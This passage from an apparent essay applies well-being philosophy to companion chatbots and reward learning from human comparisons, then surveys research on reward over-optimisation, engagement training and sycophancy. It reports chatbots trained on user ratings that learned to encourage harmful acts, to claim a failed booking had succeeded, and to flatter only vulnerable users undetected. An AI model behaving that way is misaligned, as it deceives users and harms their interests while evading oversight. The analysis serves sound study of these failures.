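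Fletcher replies that everything on his list already involves the person's own attitudes. Friendship consists partly of affection, so a relationship in which Clara felt none would not be a friendship, and nobody would have to say that it benefited her. Reichlin objects that being fond of a friend is different from wanting friendship. In *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2017) describes Jill, who grew up in a strict religious household and falls in love with Jacqueline. The relationship is happy and supportive, but Jill believes it is wrong and would take a potion to end her love if she could. Van Weelden thinks the relationship is still good for her in some respect, and this seems right. If so, something can be good for a person who wishes she did not have it, although it's hard to imagine Jill benefiting if she also felt no warmth towards Jacqueline.

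People also worry that a list theory licenses paternalism. If friendship is good for Clara regardless of what she wants, a company might feel entitled to push her into it. Fletcher answers that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may force it on you. Rice and Reichlin also list autonomy as a good, so by their own standards overriding Clara's decision would be bad for her in one respect. And a list need not prescribe the same life for everyone. The blog post *"Objective Menu" Theories of Wellbeing* (2015) compares it to a menu, from which people can choose according to their tastes without ordering every dish.

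These replies refute the claim that the theory *permits* coercion, but they help a chatbot company less than they help a neighbour, who can simply leave Clara alone. The company has to make some of the chatbot's responses more likely than others, and if it believes Clara is missing something, it has a reason to steer her that a strict preferentist lacks. It could respect her autonomy by having the chatbot mention friends once and drop the subject if she asks, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give her request.

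### Hybrid theories

Some philosophers try to combine the strengths of both views. On Lauinger's theory, friendship is part of a person's well-being only if it is objectively valuable and she desires it. This avoids the conclusion that worthless things become good for people who want them, and the conclusion that people benefit from things they don't care about.

List theorists object that Lauinger must deny that friendship is good for anyone who doesn't desire it. He replies that almost everyone does. An extreme introvert may spend her days alone because other people have hurt her badly, or because she finds any change of routine very hard. She is avoiding the risks and disruption that come with friends, so her solitude is poor evidence that she doesn't want friendship itself. Lauinger also argues that friendship could not benefit the rare person who neither desires it nor is capable of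 it. This is plausible, but Clara may fit neither case if she is capable of friendship and really has stopped wanting it.

On Van Weelden's hybrid theory, something is good for a person as long as she cares about it in the right way or it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes. Jill's relationship is good for her because of its own value, and a harmless hobby can be good for someone because she loves it.

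The table shows what each theory implies about two cases. In one, Ana wants real friends and never discovers that one of her friends is false. In the other, Clara no longer has any desire for friends.

| Theory | Ana's undiscovered false friend | Clara's lack of friends | Clara's nightly talks with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss if she feels the same | A loss only if friends would bring her more pleasure | Good as far as she enjoys them |
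| Desire-fulfilment theory, standard version | A loss | No loss | Good, because she wants them |
| Objective list theory | A loss | A loss | Good only for the pleasure or other listed goods they bring |
| Hybrid requiring both value and desire | A loss | No loss | Good only for listed goods that she also desires |
| Hybrid requiring either | A loss | A loss | Good if she cares about them in the right way |

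### Choices as a measuring instrument

List theorists can still take people's choices into account. Reichlin treats the near-universal desire for friends as defeasible evidence that friendship is good, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The economists who first used preferences as a stand-in for happiness also treated them as defeasible evidence.

A company that trains on comparisons then needs to know how accurate they are and in which direction they err. Random mistakes are not the main concern. Suppose reply B, which asks Ana about her friend, is better for her than reply A by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. If raters responded only to that difference, 73% would pick B. If a fifth of them guessed instead, about 68% would, and with enough raters the company could still tell that B was better.

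Now suppose reply A is also two points more pleasant to read, and raters respond to this too. The gap becomes one point in A's favour, and only 27% pick B. Hiring ten times as many raters would estimate the 27% more precisely, but B would still lose. A preferentist may see no error, since people preferred A. On a list theory, however, the instrument is biased, and more data of the same kind cannot remove the bias.

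The philosophers' cases suggest several ways in which choices may undervalue friendship:

- **Imitation.** Text that merely sounds like a friend can win a comparison, just as the businessman's family wins his trust.
- **Late appreciation.** On Reichlin's account, people sometimes recognise what a friendship gave them only after losing it. A rating collected tonight comes too early.
- **Unseen benefits.** Lauinger asks about a friend who defends you when others belittle you behind your back. Reichlin thinks that you benefit even so, because the friend's silence would have been disloyal. You can't give a thumbs-up to something you never hear about.
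- **Avoidance of costs.** Lauinger's introvert turns down friendship because of what comes with it. An app that offers company without the risk of rejection could win her choices without being what she most wants.
- **Attachment to the present.** If people prefer whatever life they already have, a user who has spent a year with a companion app may choose to keep it for that reason alone.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. Hawkins's point about love suggests that people sometimes choose loyalty or honesty even when this is worse for them. A rater may pick reply B to be fair to the absent friend, even though Ana would be better off without that friend. The thought experiments show which errors to look for, but measuring how large they are in practice requires studies of real users.

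The company needs something else to check a biased instrument against before it can correct it. Reichlin's conditions suggest asking Ana a year later whether she is glad she called her friend. Her answer would probably be better evidence than her choice on the night. Clara's answer to a similar question would be misleading, because she has adapted and would report that all is well. For her, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on her present attitudes, such as whether anybody visits when she is ill.

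### Who says what counts as friendship

A visitor at the bedside might be a friend, or might have come out of duty, like the visitor in Stocker's example. The company must already have an idea of what friendship is to interpret even this evidence. The same is true of most items on the lists, since "friendship", "loving relationships", "achievement", "self-respect" and "virtue" are thick words, or close to it. A company that adopts Fletcher's list has only named what it wants to measure.

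Fletcher accepts that philosophers are still working out the nature of each item, and replies that hedonists are also still waiting for an account of pleasure. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a designer can't wait for philosophers to settle what friendship is. If she counts everyone Clara sees regularly, a tennis partner is a friend, as Phelan's loose account of friendship would allow. If she requires the deep mutual care of Aristotle's best friendships, Clara may have had only one friend in her life. Both standards have respectable defenders, and they would lead an app to treat Clara quite differently.

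Even when everyone agrees that two people are friends, it can be unclear which parts of their experience together count as friendship. Lauinger imagines watching a football game with his friend Joe in cold rain, when he is already run down. He says the time with Joe is an instance of friendship and benefits him, while the cold is only a circumstance. A designer would have to draw the same kind of distinction for Ana, and decide whether an awkward call about a forgotten birthday is part of the friendship or one of its drawbacks.

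Somebody has to make these decisions, whether the company's staff, philosophers or the users themselves. The menu view would let Ana and Clara choose which goods to pursue, but someone must still decide which goods are on the menu. Reichlin relies on ordinary people's considered judgments about what makes a lasting contribution to a good life, and Fletcher's comparison of the two otherwise identical lives also requires a judgment. A company could collect such judgments from the public by asking whether a person is better off for having a particular friend. That differs from asking which of two replies is better, although people might still answer by picking one of two options.

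## Whether comparisons can pin down what friendship is

A company that treats people's choices as evidence about friendship needs to know how much it could ever learn from them. Suppose it can collect unlimited comparisons from unlimited raters, and has not yet trained a chatbot on any. It wants a reward function, a rule that gives every reply a score, and it hopes the comparisons will rule out all but one.

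*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable if several functions would fit the data equally well, no matter how much of it there was. This is harmless if all the functions that fit would lead the chatbot to the same replies, because the company can then use any of them.

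In theory, comparisons can reveal a great deal about a person's reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and repeatedly compare every possible stretch of behaviour with every other, their choices determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. Occasional mistakes help because people make them more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate indicates how much better one option is. Without mistakes, the choices would show only which option is better.

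But the proof assumes that people compare everything, that a single reward lies behind all their choices, and that those choices follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues themselves think real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly, and there are particular reasons to doubt them when people judge friendship.

### Agreeing with Ana or caring about her

Nobody can compare every reply to every message, so the company has to fit its reward function to a sample of comparisons. It could end up with a function that gives a reply 2 points if it agrees with what Ana plans to do and 0 otherwise, or one that gives those 2 points only if the reply is good for her. In the table, the first three messages are training data and the one about the birthday quarrel is new.

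| Ana's plan | One reply | The other reply | Scores for agreeing | Scores for caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise to her friend for snapping at her | "Yes, apologise" | "You did nothing wrong" | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Visit her friend in hospital, though she is busy | "Go" | "She'll understand if you don't" | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Ask about a loan her friend has forgotten | "Ask her" | "Let it go" | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
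| Cut her friend off over the birthday | Reply A | Reply B | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

In the training data, Ana always plans something sensible, so the two functions give identical scores. Both therefore predict, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that 88% of raters will pick the reply on the left. If 88% do, both functions fit the data perfectly, and adding more raters would not distinguish them. For the birthday quarrel, the function for agreeing predicts that 88% will pick reply A, while the function for caring predicts 12%.

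The obvious remedy is to show raters the birthday quarrel as well. Somebody who already understands the difference between agreeing and caring could write the pair that tests it, as with the questions about integrity in *Full-Stack Alignment*. The company might not even need that person, since it could fit several reward models to the same data, find pairs that they rank differently, and send those pairs to the raters. This seems to me the right answer to most worries about ambiguity, because if the data fit two explanations, the company has a reason to collect different data.

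The remedy still has limits. If the raters pick B, they rule out a function that rewards agreeing, but not one that rewards asking questions or sounding wise. If they pick A, the comparisons have pinned down something other than Ana's good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which a utility function can take any form, so one that rewards only exactly what a person did will always fit. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out that people are trying to *avoid* getting what they want.

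In practice, a reward model doesn't treat all functions as equally likely. It starts from a language model, and people write a great deal about caring for friends and nothing about a rule that fits three messages and then scores the rest erratically. But they also write a great deal about flattery, and agreement is easier to detect in a reply than care. According to Skalse and colleagues, when new situations differ greatly from the training data, the learnt reward depends mostly on the learning method's built-in biases. They also prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Most sources they studied have similar gaps within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. For Ana's chatbot, this is a reason to collect ratings on a wider range of quarrels rather than add raters for the same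 ones.

### What one score averages over

Raters who have compared every reply may still disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which question she thought she was answering.

They prove that the usual method combines these hidden differences by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks each reply by the probability that a rater prefers it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. With unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, the learnt scores give the same ranking.

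Suppose a third reply, C, tells Ana that it is childish to care about birthdays. Six in ten raters think friends should take your side, and rank the replies A, B, C. The other four think the absent friend deserves a fair hearing, and rank them B, C, A because they would rather see Ana scolded than her friend condemned.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
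| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Without reply C, A would score higher than B. So B's lead over A depends partly on what people think of C, which has nothing to do with whether A or B is better for Ana. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the six who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

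Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover, from comparisons alone, how good each reply is on average for the people concerned. This is because the same comparisons can arise whichever reply is better on average. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. If those who choose A gain 1 point from it and those who choose B gain 10, B is better on average by 3.4 points. If those who choose A gain 10 and those who choose B gain 1, A is better by 5.6 points.

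Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. A line telling Ana what to do if her friend frightens her could disappear the same way. Still, giving strong feelings less weight is not always a mistake, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

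Some disagreement does no harm. If the hidden influences behind it are independent and affect every reply alike, as random haste might, the learnt scores normally still rank replies by their average value. Different ideas of friendship don't meet these conditions, because they favour some replies over others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each reply rather than a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but they didn't give the model the criterion used for each pair. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

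The ranges were also useful for prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. Another version of the researchers' model did so 13% of the time when they used the pessimistic end of its range, and it was only two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness.

A similar model might give reply A a wide range, because some raters ask which reply is more like a friend and others ask which is better for Ana's friendship. The company could tell from the range that its raters disagree, but not what they disagree about. It could include some of the context in the message, for example that the two friends have never missed a birthday in twenty years. This would help with facts about Ana, but the company would still need to ask raters for their own ideas of what friends owe each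 other.

### A wedding and a job abroad

The company could avoid averaging over people by learning from Ana alone, but she may be unable to rank some things she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of someone offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship, and writes that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations."

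Raz does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he denies this. In his view, such a person has chosen a life that may be fulfilling in other ways but has no place for that kind of companionship. Ruth Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it matters less here, because the company wants its system to learn the idea of friendship held by people who take part in those conventions.

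Ana's own choices need not be insulting to be hard. Suppose her friend is getting married in the week when Ana would have to start a job abroad. She cannot do both, and neither seems better. One might conclude that they are equally good, but philosophers test this with what Chang calls the Small Improvement Argument:

1. The wedding is neither better nor worse than the job.
2. The same job with slightly higher pay is better than the job.
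3. The better-paid job is still not better than the wedding.
4. So the wedding and the job are not equally good either.

If the wedding and the job were equally good, any improvement to the job would make it the better option. The raise doesn't seem to do that, so the two are incommensurable.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this. Suppose Ana faces these choices on many evenings and forgets her earlier answers. She picks the wedding over the plain job half the time, so the two must have equal scores. She picks the better-paid job over the plain one 90% of the time, so its score must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The formula then predicts that she will also pick the better-paid job over the wedding 90% of the time. But if she is torn between the job and the wedding, she may still pick each half the time.

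If the company collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best it can do is a compromise:

| Choice | Ana's choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid job over plain job | 90% | 76% |
| Better-paid job over wedding | 50% | 64% |
| Wedding over plain job | 50% | 64% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more data would not improve them.

Other reward functions share this problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana, from having no preference at all, as someone might between justice and mercy. A reward function can represent indifference by giving two options the same value, but it cannot represent the absence of a preference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a reward function can encode only goals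 with no incommensurable options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people have such gaps in their preferences.

Suppose Ana turns down the better-paid job for the wedding, and then gives up the wedding for the plain job. Each choice seems permissible, yet she ends up with the plain job when she could have had the better-paid one. Some people might welcome a score that fills the gaps in her ranking, since a complete ranking would prevent this. Keeping her word to her friend would also prevent it. Several philosophers argue that once a person has chosen between incommensurable options, the choice itself can give her reason to stick to it.

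Siththaranjan and colleagues' more flexible model might fit Ana's choices better. It could give the wedding a very wide range of scores and each job a narrow one. With suitable numbers, it predicts that she will pick the better-paid job over the plain job 90% of the time and over the wedding only 54% of the time. These predictions are nearly right. But if the wedding came with a free flight, Ana would surely prefer it to the wedding without one. To give that preference a 90% probability, the model must raise the wedding's average score so much that it also predicts she will choose the wedding with the flight over the plain job 96% of the time, when she could easily still be torn between them.

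A model that allowed a different amount of randomness for each pair could reproduce all these choices without explaining them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) distinguishes several accounts of hard comparisons. One option may be better, or the two equally good, without our knowing it. The word "better" may be too vague to settle the matter. The options may be impossible to compare. Or, as Chang believes, they may be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. An even split in choices is consistent with all of these accounts. The difference would matter to a good adviser, since Ana should gather more information if she is merely ignorant, but more information may not help if the options are on a par.

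The best defence of a single score is that the reward model scores replies, not weddings and jobs. A reply can say that no salary would settle the question and help Ana think about what she could live with. Raters might prefer that reply to one that adds up the pay, and a single number can record that preference. But the defence fails if the replies themselves are incommensurable, as a gentle reply and a candid one may be. The company can test this by slightly improving the gentle reply. If raters split evenly between the two both before and after the change, the scores are hiding the fact that the replies are incommensurable.

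### Promises and the rest of a friendship

Comparisons may also mislead if the scores are attached to the wrong stretch of time. Promises, which a sum of momentary rewards cannot easily express, are the clearest case. Suppose that on Monday Ana promises her friend either a call or a visit, and on Friday she either calls or visits. We want keeping the promise to score higher than breaking it, whichever promise she made. Write r for the reward of each act:

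- If she promised a call, r(promise call) + r(call) must be greater than r(promise call) + r(visit), so r(call) must be greater than r(visit).
- If she promised a visit, r(promise visit) + r(visit) must be greater than r(promise visit) + r(call), so r(visit) must be greater than r(call).

No numbers satisfy both conditions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that many tasks have this problem when the reward depends only on the present situation and act. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but should then always move that way. They also experimented with small random environments and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks were impossible to express.

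Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a sum of momentary rewards can represent. The preferences must satisfy four standard conditions on rational preference, including the one that rules out gaps, and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth says that putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but must never reverse it. Monday's promise reverses it, because the promise determines whether a call or a visit is better on Friday.

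The solution is to let the reward depend on what has happened before. If the description of Friday includes Monday's promise, keeping the promise can earn a point and breaking it can earn none. Bowling and colleagues show that the four standard conditions alone guarantee that a suitable reward exists if it can depend on the entire history. But somebody or something must then remember that history. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning may become impractical.

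Chatbots are less limited than the agent on the grid, because a reward model normally scores a new reply together with the conversation so far, and a company could also have raters compare whole transcripts. If Ana told the chatbot on Monday that she had promised to visit, a reply on Friday that suggests a quick call instead could get a lower reward. So the formal result is not a serious obstacle to learning about promises that appear in the text.

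However, most of a friendship never appears in a transcript. Suppose two users send the same message about a forgotten birthday. The first user's friend forgot because her own mother was dying. The second user's friend has been using her for years and remembers her only when short of money. Reply B is better for the first user, and something closer to A may be better for the second. Even a wise contractor, seeing the same text in both cases, can only judge which reply is better on the whole. Unlimited comparisons would estimate that judgment very precisely but would not separate the two friendships.

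Using Ana's own choices would bring in some of the missing facts, but unless she writes those facts down, they are hidden context for the reward model. She also may not know why her friend forgot, and she won't know tonight whether the friendship will survive. A wise judge could account for what she doesn't know by rewarding replies that ask questions before giving advice, as B does.

Loyalty raises a further difficulty because it partly concerns what a friend *would* do. A friend who has never had a chance to betray Ana may be loyal or merely untested. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that rewards for the present moment cannot express most "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. It also shows that such rewards can combine several goals only by adding them up with fixed weights. Comparing longer transcripts would show raters more of what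 a chatbot does, but to learn what it would do under temptation, they would have to put it in tempting situations.

### What would settle the matter

A reward model's scores alone don't show whether it has learnt about friendship. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to preferences about behaviour, much as a word means nothing until it refers to something. A reply might score highly because it agrees with the user or because it shows care, so researchers have to examine how the model ranks a caring reply that disagrees against an uncaring one that agrees.

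Researchers could train several language models into reward models on the same comparisons, leaving out every case in which agreeing with Ana would be bad for her. They could then test the reward models on those cases. If the models disagreed, the comparisons would not have determined the answer. If they agreed, the comparisons and what the language models already knew would have been enough to determine an answer, but the models might have agreed on rewarding flattery rather than friendship.

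To tell which, the researchers would need judgments other than overall preferences. They could ask people who know both friends whether a reply is fair to the absent friend and whether it treats her as replaceable. They could also change one fact at a time. A model that has learnt about friendship should move sharply towards B if Ana's message mentions that her friend's mother was dying, and much less if the message is only angrier. A model that responded to the anger and ignored the dying mother would have learnt to agree with Ana, however well it predicted the raters' choices.

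## What happens when a system is trained hard on approval or engagement

A reward model can rank almost every ordinary reply correctly and still be a bad training target for a chatbot. Researchers usually test it on replies that some chatbot wrote, but training favours whatever scores highest, including kinds of reply that the chatbot rarely wrote before.

### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a reward model gives a reply to Ana one point for each reassuring sentence. Ordinary replies are equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three such sentences, and each sentence does her one point of good. But one reply in a hundred contains nine. That reply scores 9 but is worth −3 to Ana because it leaves her certain that her friend is worthless. On random pairs of replies, this reward model would rank the worse one higher less than 2% of the time.

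Now suppose the company drafts several replies and sends Ana the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

| Replies drafted | Average score of the reply sent | Average worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 6.8 | −0.8 |

Ana is better off with four drafts than with one. With a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a nine-sentence reply, and such a reply always gets the highest score. The score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Reward hacking is a broader term for any way of raising the reward signal that fails the purpose the signal was meant to serve.

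Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human comparisons are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained other reward models on its labels. When they optimised against one of these imitations, the judge's own score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was

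R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the judge's score, and d measures how far the replies have moved from where they started. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results.

Random error in a reward model wouldn't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a score equals true quality plus independent noise of the same spread, and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so the replies keep improving. For replies to get worse, a pattern that held in the training data has to stop holding, as with the nine-sentence reply. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length.

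More data increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

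In both experiments the artificial judge is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels may also differ from what people want, and that they did not measure this difference. For friendship, it is more worrying than the difference they did measure.

### Keeping users talking

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model without asking anyone to judge replies. The company started with 50 million partial conversations and, in the basic version, labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. The reward model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies at each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

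Conversations became up to 70% longer. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, the best reward model raised the share who were still using the app after thirty days by 30%. The paper's summary says that the longer conversations translated into higher retention, but its own comparison of three reward models suggests a looser connection:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
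|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. So even two measures of engagement can favour different replies.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. This is plausible, but the company relied on the reverse inference, that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. People may also keep talking because they are lonely, because they are arguing with the character, or because the character makes it hard to say goodbye. The researchers did not measure whether users felt better or saw more of their friends. They collected star ratings, and 84% of rated replies got the maximum. A reward model trained to predict top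 ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, which was within the margin of error.

The experiment therefore shows that engagement is easy to increase, but not whether the increase helped or harmed users. Chai also did very little search, picking the best of four replies, whereas Gao and colleagues picked the best of up to 60,000.

Recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for people, have relied on user feedback for longer than language models have. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which such systems acquired incentives to influence their users in harmful ways. These results support Russell's claim that social media algorithms learn to make people's clicks more predictable. But we can't infer from an incentive how much recommender systems have changed what people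 want from their friends.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A rating, unlike a return visit, is an explicit judgment. Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training models directly on user ratings. They used small open models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and had other language models play the users and give the ratings.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot had prior safety training and behaved well at first, but learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

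The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. They gave these users traits that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give this group harmful encouragement and still gave everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, did not detect the difference.

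Filtering the training data only partly helped. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers deliberately built the weakness into them. It therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. It is plausible, though, that one user in fifty sometimes rewards bad advice. Williams and colleagues also note an advantage of paid raters. A chatbot normally has no information about the contractor who will judge its reply, so it can learn what works on raters in general but can't adapt to one person's weak points.

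In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It would probably have answered Ana's message with something like reply A.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the sycophancy. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

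Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. The episode does give some support to critics of thin signals, because it shows that users can approve of worse behaviour while people with a fuller idea of good behaviour notice a problem. However, the testers were also more experienced than ordinary users and spent more time looking for faults, so their fuller idea of good behaviour may not be why they noticed the problem.

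More flattery does not always win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. That may not hold for someone in Ana's position, since choosing an investment is rarely as upsetting as a quarrel with a friend.

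### What comparisons reward

People's careful comparisons of two replies should be harder to corrupt than heart reactions or return visits. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 such comparisons from a public dataset. They had an AI model label each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

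Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But the effect was small. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

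Agreement is often the right response. If Ana says she ought to apologise for snapping at her friend, a good reply agrees with her. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore distinguished agreement with sound claims from agreement with mistaken ones. They used an AI grader to work out how often the chosen reply was the more agreeable one, and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

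| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers with their own questions | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The last column comes closest to Ana's case, because it includes people who are wrong about how someone treated them. In that column, Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured replies that took the person's side, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured replies that didn't. So people clearly prefer flattering replies under some conditions, but not in every comparison.

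Halpern and colleagues warn that a small lead in score can have a large effect when the penalty for drifting from the starting point is weak, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the chatbot at first writes replies A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a lead of about 0.4 points. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 for each unit of training strength, where greater strength means a weaker penalty. The chatbot writes A 60% of the time at strength 1, 88% at strength 5, and 98% at strength 10. This happens even though the reward model predicts the raters' choices exactly.

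In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. Roughly, training makes agreement more common if high-scoring replies tend to agree with the user, and less common if they tend to correct the user. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to replies that accepted the error. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

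Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure to model them. Their mathematics supports this for an ideal reward model with unlimited data. Their experiment doesn't establish it, because they measured the scores of reward models, not the choices of the people whose preferences trained them.

Some sycophancy may come from an earlier stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. Much of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example replies. Training on preferences then raised it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's score on a test of social flattery rose from 53% to 84% after training on example replies, then to 88% after preference training.

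This is good evidence against blaming preference training for everything. Preferences could still have an indirect effect, though, because example replies can come from other chatbots. OpenAI, for instance, says it fine-tunes on replies written by people or by existing models. If those models had learned flattery from raters, their replies could pass it on.

The results of Yang and colleagues are also more consistent with those of Shapira and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. If reward models favour agreement on some questions and correction on the rest, preference training could have a small average effect and still make some answers much worse.

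Flattery can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user in front of a message, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Sycophancy varies widely among models tested in 2026. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), 17 models reversed their stance on between 5% and 56% of topics, and more capable models generally did so less often. But progress has not been steady. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose in generation 2.5 and returned to about its earlier level in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend across 102 models. Some older tests are now too easy to be useful, since several recent models in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) scored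 at or near zero for sycophancy on questions like those of Sharma and colleagues.

### A faulty proxy, a manipulable judge and a wrong aim

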